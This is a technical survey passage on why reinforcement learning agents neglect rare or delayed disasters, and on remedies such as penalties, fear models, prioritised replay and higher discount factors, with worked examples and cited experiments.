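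Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, show how much the loss of future reward can matter. They trained simulated robots to move forward in two versions of the same tasks. In the episodic version, a fall ended the episode and the robot lost all later reward. In the continuing version, the robot received a penalty of 10 for a fall, then the simulator reset it and it continued to earn reward. In most cases, robots trained on the continuing version fell more often. A humanoid trained on that version with the soft actor-critic algorithm fell 163.5 times per 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times for its episodic counterpart.

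Under the rewards it was given, falling was the better choice for the humanoid. It earned 8.0 per step instead of 6.2, or about 18,500 more over 10,000 steps, and lost only about 1,600 to falls. For an agent with γ = 0.99, losing an endless future of 6.2 per step would reduce the return by about 620, far more than 10. An explicit penalty can take the place of that lost future. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 in the continuing version, falls decreased in 15 of 20 robot-algorithm combinations. For the same humanoid, they dropped from 215 to about 2 with almost no loss of other reward.

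Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, distinguish the value an agent loses when it is destroyed from the value it loses while recovering. They train a one-tenth-scale racing car that can usually recover from a crash and drive on. If the algorithm treats a crash as a termination, the agent loses the whole value of later driving. If it counts the recovery time correctly, the agent loses only a fraction 1−γᵏ of that value when recovery takes k steps, or about a third for their average recovery of 38 steps. If it treats the crash as a time-out, the agent loses only a penalty proportional to its speed, which applies in every version.

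The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision on three simulated tracks, with 50 runs per track. "Centring" means subtracting the average reward from every reward, which makes learning more stable.

| What a crash costs, apart from the penalty | Lab track | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery time | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Recovery time, with centring | 3% | 30% | 33% |
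| All later reward | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| All later reward, with centring | 23% | 73% | 63% |

The top row shows a risk of partial-episode bootstrapping. If designers label a real disaster as a time-out, the agent learns to expect rewards that it will never receive, so the disaster barely lowers its estimated return.

With centring, however, agents that stood to lose all later reward in a crash crashed more often than those that stood to lose only recovery time. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the neural network, which fails to represent the very sharp drop in true value just before a crash that ends all later reward. Their results cover only crashes from which the car can recover.

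An explicit penalty may also have no effect if the agent cannot lose more than it has. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when a budget runs out, and compares this to limited liability in business. In its example, an AI assistant can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20, or a very detailed one, which earns 10 with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100. The average payoffs are 7 and 4.5. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and only one round left, it cannot lose more than 10 either way. The averages become 8 and 9, so it gives the detailed answer, and raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice.

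When more rounds remain, an agent that runs out of budget also loses its future rewards. In one numerical example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when the horizon grew from 100 to 200 steps. They point out that the person the agent works for may have to bear the whole loss and may care about a much longer period than the agent does.

### The Queue of Cars

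In the Queue of Cars, another task from Pardo and colleagues, the agent has to weigh lost time against the risk of a crash. A car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of advancing one slot, while trying to overtake gives it an 80% chance of advancing and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no other reward or penalty, so a collision lowers its return only by ending its chance of reaching the exit.

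With a time limit, the best action depends on the time left, even without discounting. If the car is one slot from the exit on the last step, it should overtake, because that gives it an 80% chance of getting out, compared with 50% for queuing. With two steps left, it should queue first, then overtake on the last step if it still has to. This plan succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. A car with nine slots to cross in nine steps has to advance every time, which has a 13% chance of happening if it overtakes and 0.2% if it queues. Agents with a clock learned to adapt their choices to the time and distance left, while those without one learned fixed strategies that varied with the random seed.

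Discounting can produce the same recklessness when there is no time limit at all. Pardo and colleagues do not analyse that version, and the calculation that follows is not from their paper. Let V be the value of being in the present slot and W the value of being in the next one. If the car stays in the queue until it advances, then

V = γ(0.5W + 0.5V), so V = 0.5γW / (1 − 0.5γ).

If it keeps trying to overtake until it advances or crashes, then

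V = γ(0.8W + 0.1V), so V = 0.8γW / (1 − 0.1γ).

In the last slot, the reward of 1 replaces γW, which does not affect the comparison. Overtaking is better when 0.8(1 − 0.5γ) > 0.5(1 − 0.1γ), which simplifies to 0.3 > 0.35γ. The agent therefore overtakes when γ is below 6/7, or about 0.857.

W cancels out, so the threshold is the same in every slot and the agent overtakes in every one. It gets past each slot safely with a probability of 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, and past all nine with a probability of (8/9)⁹, or about 35%. The agent has about a 65% chance of crashing, but would be certain to reach the exit if it stayed in the queue. If it doesn't crash, it reaches the exit in about 10 steps on average instead of 18.

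At γ = 0.99 the agent stays in the queue, because queueing is worth 0.84 and overtaking only 0.32. It does so only because the 10% risk of collision is so large. If the risk were 0.1% per attempt, with the same 80% chance of advancing, the threshold γ above which the agent queues would rise to about 0.998, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would overtake in every slot. This would save about seven steps per trip, but the agent's chance of crashing would be about 1.1% per trip, or roughly two in three over 100 trips.

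### Rewards for staying alive

Designers often add a survival bonus, a constant reward b for every step on which the agent has not fallen or crashed. The agent then loses more if it is destroyed, because the bonus adds as much as b/(1−γ) to the value of carrying on.

An agent earns nothing after an episode terminates, so the sign of the rewards determines whether ending the episode is attractive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows its environment. For such an agent, death is equivalent to a state with a reward of zero. If rewards are never negative, it avoids certain death, and if they are all negative, it seeks death. A designer who gives a robot a reward of −1 per step to make it hurry may therefore give it a reason to crash. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of these penalties is worth −100, so if a crash ends the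 episode, crashing is better than continuing forever unless the crash penalty is more than 100. Vasan and colleagues also use a reward of −1 per step, but they avoid this problem because only reaching the goal ends the penalties.

Implementation errors can give learning algorithms the same bias. Many implementations of imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations, incorrectly give terminal states a value of zero, according to *DERAIL* (2020). The paper includes a test with three states, in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

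If the bonus is too large, the agent merely stands still. Suppose that a robot earns b per step for staying upright and a further r per step for walking, but that walking has a hazard h of a fall that ends the episode. Standing still carries no risk. This is the recurring-hazard example again with a gain of r/b, so the robot does better to stand still when

b > r(1−γ) / (γh).

With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and a 1% chance of falling at each step, standing still is better if the bonus is more than about 1.01. This threshold rises to about 10 for a skilled walker with a 0.1% chance of falling, and drops to about 0.1 for a beginner with a 10% chance. An agent may therefore settle on standing still early in training, when it is likely to fall, and never get the practice it needs to walk safely.

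Reda and colleagues tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged robot. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best walking. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step. The researchers describe both failures as local optima, which fits the idea that the agent settles too early. They also found that robots stand still more readily if the agent chooses joint angles instead of forces, because one fixed set of angles is enough to keep the robot upright and earning the bonus.

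In an endless task, the survival bonus needed to make standing still better than walking falls to zero as γ approaches 1, because even a tiny hazard eventually loses the agent more reward than walking gains. This may partly explain why a Hopper agent that Pardo and colleagues trained with γ = 1 and no clock stayed in place and collected its bonus, although training was also very unstable in that setting. A survival bonus gives little protection near a time limit, because with n steps left, a bonus of b per step adds at most nb to what the agent can lose. The Hopper agents that threw themselves forward at the end of their episodes did so despite receiving a survival bonus.

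## Disasters that are missing from training data or forgotten

Even an agent whose objective gives a disaster full weight has to learn which actions lead to it, and how often. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent which starts with no knowledge and learns directly from experience will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. Until then, its estimates are the same as if the disaster were impossible, whatever the discount factor or the penalty. An agent that has experienced the disaster can also forget what it learned.

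### The chance of seeing nothing

If an event has probability p in each of n independent samples, the chance that it never occurs is (1−p)ⁿ.

| Probability per sample | Never occurs in 1,000 samples | In 100,000 samples | In 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
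| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |

In the delayed-disaster example, one sample is a whole run of 1,000 steps without the precaution. Each run has a 1% chance of disaster, so after 100 runs, or 100,000 steps, there is still a 37% chance that the agent has never experienced a disaster.

A record of n steps without a failure puts an upper limit on p, the probability of failure per step. The 95% confidence limit is the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 steps without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.0003, but not that it is zero.

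In the recurring-hazard example, an agent that has seen no catastrophe estimates h as zero and chooses the fast mode for any gain in reward. If the true hazard were 0.0003, an agent with γ = 0.9999 should choose the fast mode only if it at least quadrupled the reward. In the delayed-disaster example, where the loss is 10,000 and the precaution costs 1, it would take 30,000 runs without a disaster to show that the expected loss is below the cost of the precaution, or 30 million steps at 1,000 steps per run.

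When samples are small, most agents underestimate the probability of a rare disaster and a few greatly overestimate it, although the estimates are correct on average. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 100 independent samples of an event with a probability of 0.1%. About 905 never see it and estimate its probability as zero. The other 95 or so estimate it as at least 1%, or ten times the true probability.

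In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) measure this problem by the relative error, which is the standard deviation of a single sample divided by the probability p being estimated. For plain counting, the relative error is √((1−p)/p), or about 100 when p is one in 10,000. The standard bound they use implies that an estimate within 10% of p, with 95% confidence, needs at most about 2,000/p samples, or 20 million for the same p.

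Importance sampling can greatly reduce this number. Designers simulate a modified world in which the disaster is common, then give each observed disaster less weight to correct for the change. If they raise the probability from one in 10,000 to one in ten, each disaster counts as a thousandth of one. With a well-chosen modification, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the disaster's original probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It searches for a modified version of the model that often produces the unwanted event, then uses that version to estimate how often the original would produce it. The paper tests this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the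 settings that were easiest to verify.

However, someone has to specify the event before either kind of sampling can begin, and the designers need a simulator or a model whose probabilities they can compute. Importance sampling does not help with a disaster that nobody has thought of or that the simulator cannot produce.

### How an agent forgets a disaster

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store recent experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how an agent trained this way can keep returning to a disaster that it had learned to avoid:

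1. Early in training, the agent causes the disaster several times. The examples enter the buffer, and the network learns to give low values to the actions that led there.
2. The policy improves, so the agent stops visiting the disaster and collects no new examples.
3. Ordinary experience gradually pushes the old examples out of the buffer. With a buffer of a million steps and episodes of 1,000 steps, the last one is gone after 1,000 clean episodes.
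4. Training continues on safe states only. Because the same parameters determine the network's estimates for every state, each update can also shift its estimates for the dangerous ones, and no example remains to correct them.
5. Eventually a dangerous action looks attractive again. The agent takes it, the disaster happens, and the cycle restarts.

An agent can forget disasters when it uses a neural network to estimate values. An agent that stores a separate value for each state and action in a table does not have this problem, since updating one entry does not change the others. Keeping every experience in the replay buffer would not fully solve the problem, because disasters would make up an ever smaller share of the samples.

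Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases as the player moves right and uphill. Going past either edge kills the player and ends the episode. The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that uses deep Q-learning, quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with more training it came to always move right. This is probably because the reward rises all the way to the edge, and a network with no recent examples of falling extrapolates that rise beyond it.

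The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a classic task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

### Intrinsic fear

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps. They call k the fear radius. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each. Catastrophes are few, so the algorithm can afford to keep every danger state permanently, and the fear model does not forget them. (Equal sampling also makes F exaggerate the danger when catastrophes are rare, so it is closer to a warning score than a true probability.)

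The DQN then learns towards the target

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, max Q is the estimated value of the best action there, and λ is a "fear factor" that sets the size of the penalty. The paper leaves γ out of this formula, although it multiplies max Q in the ordinary target. If the next state is itself a catastrophe, the target is simply r − λ. The penalty starts at zero and grows to full strength during training, which made learning more stable.

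In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the runs with repeated failures, the fear model's penalty applied only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved.

The results on three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, were more mixed. Agents with a fear model scored higher in all three. They also died less often in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they died about as often as the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in several thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly. So part of the benefit came from faster learning rather than from remembering disasters.

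Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty does little harm if a good policy seldom needs to go near danger. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, the average reward falls by at most λε, where ε is the share of time that the best policy spends in danger states. At λ = 40, this bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.5%, because it then equals 1, the full range of the reward. Surgical robots and racing cars have to work close to danger, so they would not meet the condition.

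Their second theorem concerns an imperfect fear model, and it allows the agent to plan with a discount factor γ′ lower than the true γ. If e is a bound on the fear model's error, which shrinks as data accumulate, the loss in average reward is at most proportional to

λe(1−γ)/(1−γ′) + (γ−γ′)/(1−γ′).

Lowering γ′ reduces the first term, the damage from the fear model's mistakes, and increases the second, the loss from being short-sighted. When λe is below 1, the best choice is γ′ = γ. When λe is above 1, the formula is lowest at γ′ = 0. Lipton and colleagues do not recommend setting γ′ to 0, because e is only an upper bound on the error, but they prefer a γ′ no higher than γ. With λ = 40, the formula favours the shorter horizon when e is above 2.5%.

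Poor knowledge of a danger calls for a shorter horizon, which conflicts with the longer horizon needed to account for a distant disaster. The fear model reduces this conflict a little because it applies the penalty up to k steps earlier, and even a short-sighted agent responds to an immediate penalty. But protecting an agent in the delayed-disaster example would require a radius of about 1,000 steps, and the agent would need to have suffered the disaster already.

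### A large penalty does not prevent forgetting

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty would make an agent reliably safe. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in the video game Pong, and as losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. In both games, the penalty was larger than the maximum reward for an episode, so the agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. A human overseer blocked all catastrophes at first, then stopped, leaving only the penalty to discourage them.

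The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no penalty, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, the rate levelled off above zero. The discount factor of 0.99 cannot explain this result, because the catastrophe followed almost immediately from the action.

To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues took a trained Pong agent and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe per episode. They switched off further learning, the random element in its choice of actions, or both:

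| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not reduce the attempts. Freezing the network did, and making both changes eliminated them. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

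Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. Their test shows that the catastrophes return when the agent keeps learning, but it does not separate forgetting for lack of examples from noise in the updates. The problem can also occur without a replay buffer, since this agent used A3C, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. Freezing the network after training stops the drift, but designers who do this should check which version they have saved, since a network frozen at a bad moment might choose the catastrophic action 30% of the time.

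In the same experiment, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to take over from the human and block dangerous actions. For Pong, the classifier needed 120 labelled catastrophes. An untrained agent attempted one about every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation, the human needed roughly four hours to collect them. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. Because examples of an agent's remaining failures take longer to collect as its behavior improves, the researchers suggest training agents to seek out catastrophes early, for example in simulation.

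### Forgetting in current algorithms

These experiments used small networks and older algorithms, but agents trained with newer algorithms still forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates; soft actor-critic (SAC), which had a replay buffer of a million steps; and Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains in it.

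PPO and Drama lost their skill at the first kind of parking as soon as training on the second began. SAC kept it until about step 1,250,000. By then its replay buffer had started to overwrite the earliest experience, and only a quarter of the buffer still came from the first task. A rare disaster would never fill a quarter of a buffer, so this result gives little reason to expect that a few surviving examples would be enough to prevent forgetting.

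When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone, so the networks were large enough to retain all four. They also tried training PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. By the end of training, the success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without this penalty and 76 with the best settings for it.

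In this study the researchers changed the task, whereas in Adventure Seeker the data changed because the agent improved. The mechanism is the same, but a change of task is more abrupt, so the drop may not be the same size in Adventure Seeker.

A larger replay buffer delays forgetting, but keeping everything can hurt performance. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small buffers made forgetting in Q-learning severe and unstable, but that both forgetting and performance were best at an intermediate size.

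### Replaying rare events more often

Uniform sampling makes little use of a rare event even while it is in the buffer. If a network trains on 32 random experiences per step from a buffer of a million, it will use any one experience about 32 times before the buffer overwrites it, out of 32 million samples in total. Prioritised replay instead samples an experience more often if the network's prediction for it was badly wrong.

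Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used it to train a driving agent on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Besides its reward, the agent received a cost based on the estimated probability and severity of a collision, and had to keep that cost below a limit. The cost was close to zero nearly all the time, with occasional spikes. Li and Okhrin gave each experience the priority

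priority = w₁ × (error in predicted reward) + w₂ × (error in predicted cost),

and adjusted the weights so that whichever error was larger counted for more.

Under the strictest cost limit, the agent trained with prioritised replay posed an average risk of 0.071 to other road users across 75 scenes it had not seen in training. The average was 0.165 without prioritised replay and 0.398 for an agent trained with no risk cost. Prioritised replay also lowered the risk at both looser limits, though by less. Without it, the agent failed to meet the limit during training. Risk varied widely between scenes, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. The figures are also estimates of risk, not counts of crashes.

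Lipton and colleagues had tried something similar, sampling catastrophes more often, and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. The results may differ because Li and Okhrin's cost rises in a near miss, well before any collision, so their agent keeps producing useful examples even when it drives well. In Adventure Seeker, a player one step from the edge earns the highest reward in the game, and the reward gives no sign of danger until the player falls. The fear model succeeded where resampling failed because it, too, gave the agent a warning that occurred more often than the catastrophe itself.

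Other recent work uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest losses observed to larger ones. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a replay scheme that favours extreme samples, and reports fewer violations of safety limits during training at a competitive level of reward. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses it because estimates of CVaR rest on very few observations when the tail is extreme. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the costs of recent runs still resemble those of a safe reference distribution, instead of fitting the tail, and switches the agent to recovery behaviour when they do not. This reduced the frequency and severity of violations in training.

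Extrapolation works only if the disaster is a larger version of losses already in the data. An agent may learn something about a market crash from a record of small falls, but it can't learn anything about a battery fire from a record of a robot's bumps and scrapes.

### When training cannot use the examples

Even with enough examples, gradient descent may fail to find a safe solution. This method improves a solution x in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. Lam and Meesena study objectives of the form

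f(x) + w × p(x),

where f is the average loss, p is the risk of a rare disaster and w is the weight on that risk. To balance the two terms, w has to be roughly 1/p at the best solution. If the acceptable probability is 0.001%, the weight is about 100,000.

That weight causes trouble when training starts from a risky solution. At the start, p may be thousands of times larger than at the best solution, which makes the gradient huge. A normal step then moves the solution far past the target, and returning takes an extremely long time. A step small enough to prevent this makes almost no progress once the gradient has shrunk. Lam and Meesena prove that in some problems no schedule of constant or shrinking steps avoids both problems, even when the gradients contain no noise. They recommend a "safe start", meaning a first solution whose risk is already about as low as that of the best one, together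 with importance sampling or a similar method to reduce noise.

They tested this on a portfolio of ten assets, minimising the average loss in the worst 0.001% of cases, and tried six step sizes. With both the safe start and importance sampling, all 100 runs succeeded at one step size and 98 at another. If either was missing, every run failed at every step size, partly because the relevant data were so scarce. Near the best solution, plain sampling would put only about one of the 128,000 simulated returns in each run in the worst 0.001%.

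A test with a neural network was less clear-cut. The network had to classify telescope images with more than 80% accuracy and at least 99% robustness. Robustness was the share of its correct answers that stayed correct when random noise was added to the input. Lam and Meesena's unsafe start was a network already trained to 85% accuracy, with 65% robustness. For the safe start, they altered that network to give almost the same answer for every image, which made it very robust but only 67% accurate. Plain gradient descent reached both targets only from the safe start. Adam, a widely used variant that rescales each step, also reached them from the unsafe start, but at fewer step sizes.

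Neither test involves an agent, but many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same kind of update, and a heavy penalty on a rare disaster gives their objective the same form. The results suggest starting with an overcautious policy and relaxing it, instead of adding a penalty to a reckless one. But the proof that a safe start works assumes a convex objective, one with no local optima to get stuck in. Objectives in reinforcement learning aren't guaranteed to be convex, and when Reda and colleagues gave their two-legged robot a large survival bonus, it stood still and never learned to walk.

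### Disasters that people misjudge

The methods so far assume that the data, however scarce, record events correctly. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when they do not. "Black swans", rare and very harmful events that take people by surprise, are usually attributed to changes in the world. The paper proposes that they can also arise in an unchanging world, when people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

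"A Black Swan Hypothesis: The Role of Human Irrationality in AI Safety" defines a black swan as a state and action whose true probability is small but above zero, though people perceive it as zero, and whose true reward is much lower than people believe. The paper compares the real decision problem with the one people perceive and the one an agent estimates from perceived data. In a single-step decision, the type of distortion the paper studies does not change the best choice, because it keeps the rewards in the same order. The misperception can change the best choice when there are three states and two steps.

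Their main theorem is that more data removes only part of the error. As experience accumulates, the agent's estimates converge on the perceived problem, but the gap between the perceived problem and the real one remains, and better sampling cannot close it. The gap grows with the size of the misjudged losses and with their true probability. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that receives distorted data will learn a distorted model of the world.

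The evidence about people is weaker. Lee and colleagues cite the collapse of Lehman Brothers, arguing that only investors' perception changed in its last 72 hours. But a bank depends on its investors' confidence, so its situation changes when their perception does. Their insurance example suggests that people don't always neglect rare losses, since they say most people would pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10. People exaggerate some rare dangers and overlook others, so the hypothesis describes one way that disasters can arise rather than a general tendency.

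Designers can build a training environment that understates a disaster's probability or severity without noticing. A simulator that leaves out a hazard gives it a probability of zero, and more training in that simulator will not correct this. Reward clipping, a common way to stabilise learning, can understate severity. In their Space Invaders experiments, Saunders and colleagues used a DQN that clips every reward to +1 or −1, so even the worst catastrophe could reduce the agent's reward by at most one point, however often catastrophes appeared in the data.

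## Larger penalties, longer horizons and other forms of discounting

An agent with plenty of accurate data on a disaster may still neglect it, because its objective gives the disaster too little weight. Designers can increase that weight by enlarging the penalty or raising γ, or they can replace the usual form of discounting. Some of these changes fix only one of the two worked examples.

### How large a penalty has to be

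Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large a penalty must be to deter a discounting agent from any action that makes disaster unavoidable. In their model the disaster is permanent, and the agent loses C at every step after it. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to disaster within H steps. At best, the agent earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps and then loses C forever, so the action is worth at most

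(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ) / (1−γ).

A safe action is worth at least r_min/(1−γ), because the agent can then avoid disaster forever and earn at least the minimum reward r_min at each step. The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to be about 0.11 if H is 10, and about 23,000 if H is 1,000.

This bound assumes that every action has a certain outcome. If the unsafe action leads to disaster only with probability p, and the agent otherwise earns r_max forever, the action is worth at most

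(r_max − pγᴴ(r_max + C)) / (1−γ).

For this to be less than r_min/(1−γ), we need

C > (r_max − r_min)/(pγᴴ) − r_max,

which is the earlier bound with pγᴴ in place of γᴴ. (An appendix by Thomas and colleagues outlines a more general version, in which the safe action may also carry some risk.) The table gives the bound on C for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Steps to disaster, H | Certain disaster, γ = 0.99 | 1% chance, γ = 0.99 | 1% chance, γ = 0.999 |
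|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 110 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 272 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million | 271 |

In the delayed-disaster example, a single loss of about 2.3 million would be enough. The bound requires a loss of 2.3 million at every step, which at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a single loss of 230 million. This is a hundred times higher because the bound covers the worst case, in which caution reduces the reward by 1 unit at every step forever rather than only once.

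The recurring-hazard example needs smaller penalties. A penalty L for the catastrophe, on top of the lost future reward, raises the break-even gain from γh/(1−γ) to

γh × (1/(1−γ) + L).

With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.0001, a penalty of about 910 is enough to make the agent refuse a 10% gain in reward, and about 10,000 is enough to make it refuse a doubling. The penalty does not have to offset a long delay here, as it does in the delayed example, where the required penalty doubles with every 69 steps of delay.

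*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a finite penalty is sufficient in a broader class of problems, and that its size depends on the rewards, the discount rate and the longest possible time to failure. Penalties may have to be large even without discounting. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and propose a penalty of

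(r_max − r_min) × D/K.

Here D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish, and K is the smallest difference between two policies in the chance of a safe ending. For a task of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and a 1% difference in risk, the penalty is 100,000, which is just enough to outweigh 1,000 steps of full reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present this penalty as the exact threshold, but in their four-state example a smaller one was sometimes enough.

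No penalty, however large, corrects the agent's choice when discounting makes a large delayed risk count for less than a small immediate one. Suppose one action carries a one-in-a-million chance of immediate disaster, and another a 1% chance of the same disaster after 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the delayed risk has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.43 in a million. If the actions are otherwise equal, the agent chooses the second, although it is 10,000 times as likely to end in disaster. Raising the penalty scales both discounted expected losses by the same factor, so the agent still prefers the second action, by a wider margin.

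### What large penalties do to learning

A penalty can be right for only one delay. Suppose designers set the penalty at 2.3 million so that an agent with γ = 0.99 takes the precaution in the delayed-disaster example. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the agent's discounted future reward totals at most 100, and it would give up all of it to avoid a one-in-23,000 chance of an immediate disaster. In most real environments every useful action carries some small risk, so such an agent would do nothing.

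Large penalties are also hard for a neural network to learn. According to *Safe Value Functions*, as the penalty grows, the values of states from which failure is unavoidable decrease without limit, while the values of safe states stop changing once the penalty is large enough. The network therefore has to represent an ever steeper drop between them. A 0.1% error in an estimate of −2.3 million is 2,300, which is 23 times the maximum total of ordinary rewards.

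In experiments, larger penalties usually make agents safer but slower. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid containing lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. They tried penalties from 0 to 5. With small penalties the agents ended up in the lava more often, and with large ones they took longer to learn. Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off with simulated robots. The penalty doesn't always need careful tuning, though. In a grid test from *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 had almost no effect.

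A good penalty is harder to find in more complex environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a grid world where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. An agent earns points for building some patterns and removing others, and the researchers measure how much it damages the rest. They added a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. A penalty of 1 per cell was the best compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger penalties, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks. When their only task was to reach an exit, agents with even mild penalties almost never found it and were no safer.

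The penalty's size was one problem, but the agents also lost reward for changes they had not caused, because some patterns changed by themselves. This led them to destroy new growth to return the grid to its original state.

### Raising the discount factor

Raising γ corrects the relative weight of near and distant disasters, which a larger penalty cannot do. At γ = 0.9999, a 1% chance of disaster after 1,000 steps counts about 9,000 times as much as a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster now, close to the undiscounted ratio of 10,000.

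For the delayed-disaster example, a γ above 0.9954 is enough. In the recurring-hazard example, the agent stays in the safe mode only if the gain g is below γh/(1−γ). Solving this for γ gives

γ > g/(g+h),

or an effective horizon of more than 1 + g/h steps. To refuse a 10% gain, the agent needs a horizon of about 1,000 steps if the hazard is one in 10,000, and about 100,000 steps if it is one in a million. The required horizon grows as 1/h, so the rarer the catastrophe, the closer γ has to be to 1.

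A small increase in γ can even make things worse. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example that includes a choice between 1 unit now and a gain of 6 after one step followed by a loss of 8 after two. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ². At γ = 0.1 this is 0.52, so an agent choosing between these two takes the sure unit. At γ = 0.4 it is 1.12, so the agent chooses the gain despite the later loss. At γ = 0.9 it is −1.08, so the agent takes the sure unit again. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch back and forth between two options any number of times as γ rises.

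As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy eventually stops switching. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, now called a Blackwell-optimal policy. The difference between the values of two policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Unless the values are equal for every γ, this difference is zero at only finitely many values of γ, and the ranking of the two policies doesn't change above the largest of them.

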